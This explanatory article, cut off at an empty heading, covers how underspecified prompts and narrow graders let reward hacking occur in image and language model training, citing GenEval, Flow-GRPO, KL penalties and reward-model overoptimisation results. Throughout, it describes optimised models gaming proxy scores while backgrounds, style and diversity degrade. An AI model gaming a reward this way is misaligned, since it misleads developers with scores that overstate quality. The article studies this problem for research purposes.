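# How underspecified prompts let degraded AI outputs score as improvements

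## How a prompt, a grader and an optimiser produce a score

An underspecified prompt is an instruction to an AI system that omits requirements its author or users care about, so outputs of very different quality all satisfy it. Many prompts that developers use to test and train AI systems are underspecified. For example, a test of image generators may call for a picture of a bench and give full marks to every picture in which a program detects one. If a developer then trains the generator to earn more full marks, the pictures can get worse in ways the program does not measure while the score rises, and the developer may report the higher score as progress. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, or while lowering that quality. It can also happen with summaries, chatbot answers and computer code.

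A prompt describes the desired output. A grader turns an output into a number, called a proxy score because it stands in for the quality people want. The grader may be an object detector, a formula that counts overlapping words, a suite of software tests, a trained model or a person. An optimiser changes the system, or picks among its outputs, to raise the score.

### A photo of a bench

The prompt "a photo of a bench" belongs to GenEval, a benchmark for text-to-image models that Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt presented in *GENEVAL* (2023). They built its 553 prompts from templates, the simplest of which is "a photo of a" followed by an everyday object. A copy of the prompt file, *evaluation metadata.jsonl*, pairs each prompt with a record for the grader. For this prompt, the record contains the class "bench" and the count 1.

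The prompt specifies only that the picture should be a photo and show a bench. It leaves open where the bench stands, how the light falls, whether the bench looks solid enough to sit on, and whether a second picture from the same prompt should differ from the first. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) lists lighting, colour, texture, perspective and visual style among the details that written descriptions of scenes tend to omit.

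GenEval's grader is an object detector, a model that outlines and names the objects in an image. It lists every object it detects with a confidence above 0.3. If the prompt asks for a bench, the image counts as correct only if a bench is on the list. For harder prompts, the grader also checks the number of objects, their relative position and their colour, but for a single object it checks only that the object is present. The benchmark averages these results over four images per prompt.

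The detector works well for its purpose. Ghosh and colleagues found that its verdicts on 1,200 images matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. The annotators also rated how realistic the objects looked, but the GenEval score does not measure realism. A weathered bench under autumn trees and a plain bench against a blank wall both score 1 if the detector finds the bench.

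### Ways to raise the score

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n selection, leaves the model unchanged. A developer generates several images for the prompt, grades them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model draws a detectable bench 60% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. When several of the four pass, the detector's verdict provides no basis for choosing the better-looking bench.

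Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues describe in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), the model generates a group of *G* images for one prompt, the grader scores each, and training compares every image with its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of image *i*. Training makes images with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and images with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has four pictures of a bench and three pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the failed picture gets −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, regardless of background or lighting. If all four pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the scores. Liu and colleagues left single-object prompts out of their training mix because their starting model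 already passed 98% of them, and spent most of the training on position and counting.

Training on a score alone can carry a model a long way from where it began. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the model as it was before training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, write the combined objective as

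$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\right)$$

where *c* is the prompt, *x* the image, *r* the score, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible images, and is zero when they are identical. A large β holds the model close to the reference; a small one lets the score dominate. Nothing in the penalty concerns benches or backgrounds. It protects them indirectly: if the reference model drew benches in parks, a model that stays near it will probably go on doing so. Liu and colleagues reached the same GenEval score with and without the penalty, but the images from the run without it were markedly worse on separate quality measures.

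When no detector or formula exists for a quality, developers train the grader too. They show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model that gives the preferred output the higher number. A system trained only to maximise this learned reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the KL penalty. PickScore, one of the graders Liu and colleagues used, learned from human choices between images made from the same prompt. It would give a picture of a bench one number covering both its match to the prompt and its visual quality. A reward model can therefore grade properties that are not in the prompt, based on what its annotators happened to like.

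### Underspecification and ambiguity

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. In the paper's example, the prompt for a travel assistant sets the task and a friendly tone but does not mention visas or bad weather. A week's itinerary for China therefore complies with the prompt whether or not it reminds the traveller to get a visa.

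Every prompt leaves something out, but an omitted detail is essential only if somebody would miss it. The species of tree behind the bench usually isn't essential, though it might be for a botanical garden's brochure.

Requirements go missing for different reasons. According to Yang and colleagues, application developers expect the model to fill gaps with common sense, so they start with a minimal prompt and add an instruction each time they notice a failure. They therefore miss requirements that apply only sometimes, such as visas, or that the model breaks rarely but with serious consequences. GenEval's prompts are short by design. Ghosh and colleagues fitted them to what the grader could check by taking object names from the classes on which most leading detectors had been trained.

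Ambiguity can be distinguished from underspecification. A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bench" can mean a park seat or a carpenter's worktable, and the word alone doesn't show which. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example "The man picked up the bat", where the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They use "underspecification" to cover ambiguity too. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a property of language, while underspecification depends on the request together with its context. For example, "a photo of a bench" may be specific enough when a furniture shop sends it to a photographer who has shot its last three catalogues.

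Ambiguity and missing detail also have different remedies. In *Lumina-mGPT 2.0* (2025), a paper on an image generator, the instructions for a prompt rewriter call for clarifying the intent of "A transformer made of glass", which they treat as ambiguous. For "A photo of a dog", which they treat as too simple, they call for adding details such as breed, environment, lighting and composition. Specifying that the bench is a park bench removes the ambiguity but leaves the lighting unspecified.

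### What the prompt states and what the grader checks

A quality can be in the prompt, in the grading, in both or in neither, and each combination invites its own kind of error.

| In the prompt? | Graded? | Example for "a photo of a bench" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A bench is present | Little, if the grader is accurate |
| Yes | No | The picture is a photo | A drawing can pass |
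| No | Yes | The bench looks like those the detector learned from | A good picture can fail |
| No | No | Background, lighting, variety across samples | A worse picture can score as well or better |

Grading can easily miss a requirement stated in the prompt. GenEval, for example, has no check for the word "photo". Its detector sometimes fails on crude artwork, as Ghosh and colleagues observed with clip art, but this side effect doesn't reliably lower the scores of images that aren't photos. Wang and colleagues describe images from a heavily optimised, high-scoring model as close to flat drawings.

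When a grader applies a criterion that is not in the prompt, it usually makes the opposite error and marks good outputs down. Wang and colleagues show an example from a task where the model had to render given words in an image. The text was correct to a human reader but so slanted that the text-recognition program gave it 0.50 out of 1. No prompt had required upright lettering. Object detectors have the same weakness. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenEval 2* that a fixed automatic judge can fall behind as image models change. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generation, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the original GenEval grader had failed and judged that 190 met the requirements. That audit relied on another model's opinion, but such a large disagreement suggests that low marks from the old grader are now weak evidence of a bad image.

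A grader can reasonably score qualities that the prompt omits. *DynEval* (2026) scores visual quality as well as the match to the prompt, so that it can separate images that are equally correct but look very different. Most people who request a bench would accept that criterion if asked. The qualities most at risk are those that appear in neither the prompt nor the grading, because losing them breaks no instruction and doesn't lower the score.

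### How a higher score can mislead

Suppose the share of bench pictures that pass rises from 60% to 90% after some training. The pictures may have got worse. The model might now put a large, sharp bench on an empty background, which the detector handles easily but nobody would choose. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) documents this outcome for image models trained with reinforcement learning. During training, the proxy scores rose quickly while a second set of "gold" scores, meant to track real quality, fell sharply. In the text-rendering task, the richness and variety of the scenes collapsed.

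Training may also have changed nothing people care about. The earlier benches may have been easy for a person to recognise but hard for the detector, so that training improved only their detectability. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they asked 21 people to compare pictures containing text. A text-recognition program scored three optimised versions of a model at 0.87, 0.87 and 0.95, yet people called a tie on text accuracy in about 83% of votes. On general quality, the top scorer won 8% of the same people's votes, while the original model, before any optimisation, won 33%. A higher score can therefore accompany no change in one quality and a decline in another, so it helps to name the quality before judging the gain.

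A score can also exaggerate a real improvement. Liu and colleagues' model rose from 50% to 95% on GenEval's counting prompts, which request two, three or four objects. On prompts requesting five or six, it rose from 13% to 48%. The model had clearly learned something about counting, but the 95% score greatly overstates its general ability to count.

Some gains mostly hold up when checked with other measures. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports training an image model on the GenEval score, without a KL penalty, and then measuring it on a different set of prompts with six other scorers. Five of those scores rose and one, for aesthetics, dipped slightly. The other scorers also miss some qualities, so this does not prove that every unstated quality was preserved, but it is much better evidence than the GenEval score alone.

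### Prompts that leave things open on purpose

A short prompt can still be a good one. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that any description of reasonable length must omit most of what a realistic scene contains. Drawing on work about comics, they also note that people can engage more with a work when they have to fill in what is missing. Someone who types five words into an image generator may want to see what comes back, much as a client may hire an illustrator for the illustrator's ideas. Yang and colleagues also suggest leaving out requirements that a model already meets by default, so that the model is more likely to meet the rest.

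For open requests, Hutchinson and colleagues propose that a system return a set of images diverse enough to cover the different readings of the prompt. By that standard, variety is part of what the user wants, and a grader that judges one image at a time cannot measure it. For GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues had each model make four images per prompt because commercial generators did so to give users a choice. The score averages separate verdicts on the four images, so four copies of one bench score the same as four different benches.

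## Why optimisation changes the qualities nobody mentioned

Leaving a quality out of a score does not by itself make that quality worse. If a detector ignores backgrounds and they still get plainer during training, something must link them to the score. One possible link is a limited resource that stated and unstated qualities both need, so that using more of it for one leaves less for the other. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this idea and derives how much a person can lose.

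### A shared budget

In the model, a person relies on a machine to improve the state of the world. The state has $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any of them rises. Listing every attribute is impractical, so the machine maximises a proxy that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Only states that satisfy the constraint $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Because $C$ increases with every attribute, once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$. The results hold for any method of optimisation that eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

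Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases in the attributes it includes. If the state settles at some point $s^*$, then every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute $k$ ends up above its floor. Lowering it by a small amount ε frees some of the budget, which the machine can use to raise a mentioned attribute $j$ by a small amount δ. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy, so the machine had not finished optimising.

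This may do little harm, and if the floor is comfortable, the person may even prefer the final state to the original. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main one is that, for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Then, for any $u$ and any unmentioned attribute, some floor is low enough that full optimisation brings utility down to $u$ or below. Conversely, if the main condition fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

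A case with two attributes, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the theorem. Let utility be $a + b$, let the constraint be $e^a + e^b \le 2$, and start at (0, 0) with $a$ as the proxy. Each drop in $b$ lets $a$ rise slightly, so a thorough optimiser keeps lowering $b$, even though $a$ can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Utility ends near −9.3 if the floor for $b$ is −10 and near −99.3 if the floor is −100, with practically the same proxy score in both cases.

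### Four attributes, with numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

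Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no attribute can go below 0. Suppose also that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement together and lowers diversity and well-being by equal amounts.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

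At first, raising the proxy also raises utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it yields per unit of budget, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, which equals $1/(2s_i)$ in this example. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity about 0.07, so moving budget from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. The two sensitivities are equal when every attribute is at 5, and each transfer after that lowers utility. By the time the proxy reaches 14, seven times its starting value, utility has fallen back to its starting value of 16. Raising the proxy by the final 0.1 lowers utility by another 1.9.

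Utility ends only 1.9 below where it began, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Even without that floor, the optimiser would stop at 0 here, since −3 squared uses as much budget as 3 squared. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires an attribute that can fall indefinitely and keep freeing budget. Many unstated qualities probably lack that property. For example, a background cannot get plainer than blank, which limits how much a user can lose.

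### When two outputs earn the same score

Theorem 1 assumes that more of a stated attribute always raises the proxy. A pass/fail check violates that assumption, because once the detector finds the bench, a clearer bench doesn't raise the score. For such graders, it is more useful to ask which outputs training makes more likely.

The KL-regularised objective from the previous section has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, and write $p_0(x)$ for the reference model's probability of output $x$, $p(x)$ for the trained model's, and $r(x)$ for the score. Training maximises

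$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and rearranging gives

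$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for image models.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)}\; e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

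If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same for any value of β. Suppose that before training, a bench under autumn trees was three times as likely as a bench against a blank wall, and both pass. After ideal training, it is still three times as likely. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly proves that if a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with a KL penalty converges, equally rewarded options keep their initial proportions.

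When two outputs score equally, ideal training with a KL penalty preserves their relative probabilities from the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect, because a correct answer that the reference model rarely gave stays rare relative to common answers with the same score. The same property protects unstated qualities. For example, detailed backgrounds survive ideal training if detail doesn't affect the score. So when an unstated quality does drift, either outputs with and without it must score differently in some hidden way, which a weak penalty magnifies, or training must have departed from the ideal solution.

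### How a small advantage grows

Suppose 10% of a model's bench pictures have plain backgrounds and 90% have detailed ones, and the score is the detector's confidence, which is 0.95 for the plain pictures and 0.75 for the detailed ones because clutter makes the bench harder to pick out. Training multiplies the odds of a plain picture, initially 1 to 9, by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Plain pictures | Average score |
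|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.84 |
| 0.04 | 148 | 94% | 0.94 |

At β = 0.04 the average score rises from 0.77 to 0.94, though no individual picture scores higher than before. The whole gain comes from replacing detailed pictures with plain ones. The prompt didn't mention backgrounds and the detector didn't measure them directly, but they affected the score.

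The outcome depends heavily on how finely the grader scores. Suppose it passes 95% of plain pictures and 75% of detailed ones, scoring every pass 1 and every failure 0. All passing pictures then have equal scores, so optimisation doesn't change their proportions relative to one another. Even as β approaches zero, the share of plain pictures rises only from 10% to about 12%. A finely graded score can therefore change an unstated quality much more than a crude one, although graded scores usually seem more informative.

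Developers often use penalties far weaker than those in the table. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that strength, if two equally likely outputs differ in score by 0.1, the better-scoring one ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. In the bench example, a confidence gap of 0.0022 would raise the share of plain pictures from 10% to 50%. No human would notice such a difference between two images, and a detector could easily produce a gap that small by accident.

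A penalty can also weaken while β stays the same, if developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the ideal solution after $k$ such rounds is the same as the solution of a single round with β divided by $k$. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore make about 98% of the bench pictures plain. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference gave much higher true reward than lowering β, so the equivalence does not fully describe training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty also does not prevent the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outputs receive enormous undeserved scores.

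Without a penalty, the formula no longer applies. Every mixture of top-scoring outputs meets the objective equally well, and training may end at any of them. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity declines continuously without a penalty, while a KL penalty preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards lower diversity to maximising the average score, and the penalty counteracts that pressure without removing its source. These findings are consistent with the loss of image quality that Liu and colleagues saw without a penalty.

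Real training also uses a limited number of samples and adjusts parameters that affect many outputs. Rewarding one plain picture that passed can make other plain pictures more likely, including some the grader never scored. The equal-score result describes where perfect optimisation would end, and actual training can miss that point in either direction.

### Do qualities really compete?

Some qualities compete for limited space. A bench that fills the frame leaves no room for trees, and a summary at its word limit must drop one fact to include another. But an image generator that runs a fixed number of steps does as much computation for a blank wall as for a forest, so making the background plainer doesn't free up computation for the bench.

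In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) nevertheless derive a general result from a fixed budget of effort. They adapt a 1991 model by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks their employer cannot easily measure. Wang and Huang assume that a trained system retains some concern for every quality but gives extra weight to those the grader evaluates. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives equal weight to the score and its retained concern. If the grader evaluates only one quality, the system spends 80% of its effort on that quality and 20% on the other, although the person would want an even split. Under Theorem 1, the second quality would have fallen to its minimum.

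Wang and Huang acknowledge that some qualities improve together. Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so grading only accuracy may also improve coherence. They argue that this reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities but does not eliminate it, provided that at least one of those qualities is not perfectly correlated with the evaluated ones. That conclusion still depends on a fixed amount of effort, and Wang and Huang leave experimental tests to future work.

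*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more limited account, in which competition between qualities depends on how close a model is to its Pareto frontier, the set of outputs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Several qualities can improve together while the model is far from this frontier, but they start to conflict as it gets close. When Ba and colleagues trained an image model only on CLIP, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, two human-preference scores barely changed over the first 3.4% gain in CLIP score, but had fallen by about 3% and 4% by the time the gain reached 7.3%.

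This matches the four-attribute example, except that the example starts on the frontier, where the whole budget is already in use. A model with room to improve may produce a better bench and a better background at once. The dFlowGRPO model may have had such room, since most of its other scores rose. But the CLIP result does not prove that a shared budget caused the decline, because the model may have learned to exploit CLIP's mistakes, which would lower the preference scores even without a forced trade-off.

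### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as they are optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

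The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and fitted a curve to each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

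Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary answers, and a proxy that learns this pattern keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues also note a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a proxy that ignores a relevant feature can behave like one that leaves out an attribute. Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline, because if the proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score still increases true quality, though by less than the score suggests.

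In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved from the initial model, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their training settings, and Liu and colleagues' image results are more favourable to the penalty. A deeper limitation of the experiments is that a quality the gold model does not measure could deteriorate without lowering the gold score.

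*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only flaw those models exploited.

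Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not describe the relationship cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the reference model. Once $K$ exceeds roughly log $M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, although log $M$ without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. Data buys safety slowly on this account: 500 times as many comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

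### Limiting change and updating the proxy

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy measures utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But this also prevents many useful changes. In the four-attribute example, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and engagement already have the highest total that the remaining 2 units allow, so utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible if all four attributes can change.

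Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to freeze. A KL penalty needs no list because it discourages change in general, but it also limits the gain in score. In the bench example, setting β = 1 kept plain pictures down to 12% but barely changed the average score.

The second remedy is to let the person inspect the state at regular intervals, then change the proxy or switch the machine off. These inspections alone guarantee nothing, because the machine could destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial increase in revenue before the first one. The only safe choice would then be never to start it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. Small enough steps are then certain to increase utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities. In the example,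 the person would choose revenue and engagement at first and stop when all four attributes reached 5, where utility peaks at 20.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state under the model's assumptions. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, while the others stay fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the machine could trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, raising utility from 16 to 18. Trading well-being for engagement in the same way would raise it to 20. The person must still know which attributes matter and how much, and an underspecified prompt leaves out that information.

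Language model developers use a version of the second remedy when they collect new human preferences on the latest model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing a given amount of optimisation into $k$ such rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two increases $\log k$ by 0.69, but going from three to four increases it by only 0.29.

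*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, and training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Some models that overoptimised in an early round did not recover later unless training restarted from the original model.

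## Image benchmarks built on short prompts

GenEval, the source of the bench example, began as a test, but developers now also train image models to score well on it. Its prompts are short and its grader checks little beyond what they mention, so the results of that training show directly what happens to qualities that neither the prompts nor the grader covers.

### Six templates and a detector

Ghosh and colleagues filled six templates with random combinations of 80 everyday objects, 11 basic colours, the numbers two to four, and four relative positions.

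| Task | Prompts | Example | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | The detector finds a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a bear | It finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three benches | It finds exactly three |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bench | A classifier picks "red" for the bench |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a bench left of a bear | The centre of the bench is far enough to the left |
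| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red bench and a green bear | Each object has its own colour |

An image passes only if every element is right. The benchmark averages the passes within each task, then averages the six tasks. To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object, paints everything around it grey, and uses CLIP to find the colour name that fits best. Ghosh and colleagues found that this made the colour check much more accurate. It also excludes the background from that check.

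This narrow test suited the models of 2023, because lighting matters less when a model can't reliably put a bench beside a bear. The best model Ghosh and colleagues tested passed 61% of the time overall, and none got more than 15% of the position prompts right.

For training, Liu and colleagues generated new prompts with GenEval's own scripts and gave partial credit. On counting prompts the reward was

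$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number the detector finds. Three benches instead of four earn 0.75. On position and colour prompts, the right number of objects earns part of the reward, and the right position or colour earns the rest.

### Higher scores, flatter pictures

Wang and colleagues applied this training method, Flow-GRPO, to FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, to compare it with their own method, GDRO. GDRO learns from images generated in advance instead of making new ones throughout training. The researchers trained on 50,000 GenEval-style prompts and tested on 2,212 others. For each test prompt, every model started from the same random noise, so the pictures can be compared one to one.

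Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.618 to 0.893. During the same training, backgrounds became plain, objects lost their proportions, and the images became almost flat drawings. Wang and colleagues measured the change with UnifiedReward, a learned model that rates an image from 1 to 5 on its match to the prompt, its coherence and its style.

| GenEval task | GenEval score | Prompt match | Coherence | Style |
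|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |
| GDRO, step 700 | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 |

The images' coherence and style fell while their prompt-match score rose. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts describe only objects and their attributes, so an image can lose its details and still match the prompt as well as before. For example, two trains on blank paper fit one of their test prompts, "A photo of two trains", about as well as two trains in a crowded station.

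The rise in prompt match is probably mostly genuine, since the trained model draws the requested objects more often. GDRO's row supports this reading. At the same GenEval score as Flow-GRPO's step 680, GDRO's pictures kept more of their detail, yet the two prompt-match scores differ by less than 0.01. The missing backgrounds did not lower the score. A developer who used prompt match to check GenEval would have seen both scores rise, with no warning of the lost detail, because both measures compare images with the same short prompt.

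Coherence fell by 0.11 and style by 0.15 on a five-point scale, which seems small for pictures that had turned into near-drawings. UnifiedReward may be insensitive to this kind of loss, or the printed examples may be worse than the average image. Pictures from GDRO, Wang and colleagues' own method, also lost some style, but about half as much as Flow-GRPO's.

When a prompt doesn't specify a background, training can empty it or clutter it, depending on which raises the score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that training with one reward removed harmless background detail as well as unwanted decorations, until the background was flat white. It also warns that rewarding faithfulness to the prompt can clutter the picture, because a model may add objects that make the required ones easier to recognise.

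### Prompts that describe the whole scene

Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on their text-rendering task, where the prompts are much longer. One describes a realistic photograph of a highway with a billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles", in front of rolling hills and a clear blue sky. The grader is a text-recognition program that reads only the letters. In Liu and colleagues' version, the reward is 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting, with a minimum of zero.

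Flow-GRPO's model learned to draw big, upright letters that the program could read easily. In one picture, a giant banner of text replaced the map that should have been there.

| Text task | Text score | Prompt match | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 |
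| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.276 | 3.743 | 3.237 |

Here the prompt-match score rose at first, as the lettering became correct, and then fell well below its starting value as the scenery vanished. The prompt included the hills and the sky, but the model dropped them because the reward depended only on the lettering. The detailed prompts made the reward hacking visible, though they did not prevent it, because the prompt-match score fell when scenery described in the prompt was missing from the image.

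Even then, the prompt-match score was slow to show the decline. At step 160, style had already dropped by 0.08, but prompt match was still above its starting value because the gain in lettering outweighed any loss of scenery. A single score that adds up gains and losses can hide an early loss even when the prompt spells everything out.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between graders. It describes text accuracy as a reward that measures only the lettering, not whether the whole image is valid, so a drift away from natural-looking images is easy to notice. PickScore rates the whole image, so a model trained on it can drift in the same way unnoticed because its pictures still look good.

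The contrast between Wang and colleagues' two tasks is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the tasks differ in their graders and in what the model has to learn, as well as in their prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that GenEval requires larger changes, because correcting the number and position of objects alters the layout, while correcting letters mostly does not. A cleaner test would train one model on GenEval's prompts and another on the same prompts with a described setting, then grade both with the same detector. The prompts also need checking, since Liu and colleagues describe their text task as a short template about a sign that says something, whereas the prompts Wang and colleagues print describe full scenes. If the prompt had mentioned only a sign, a prompt-match score could not have reflected missing hills.

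### What people preferred

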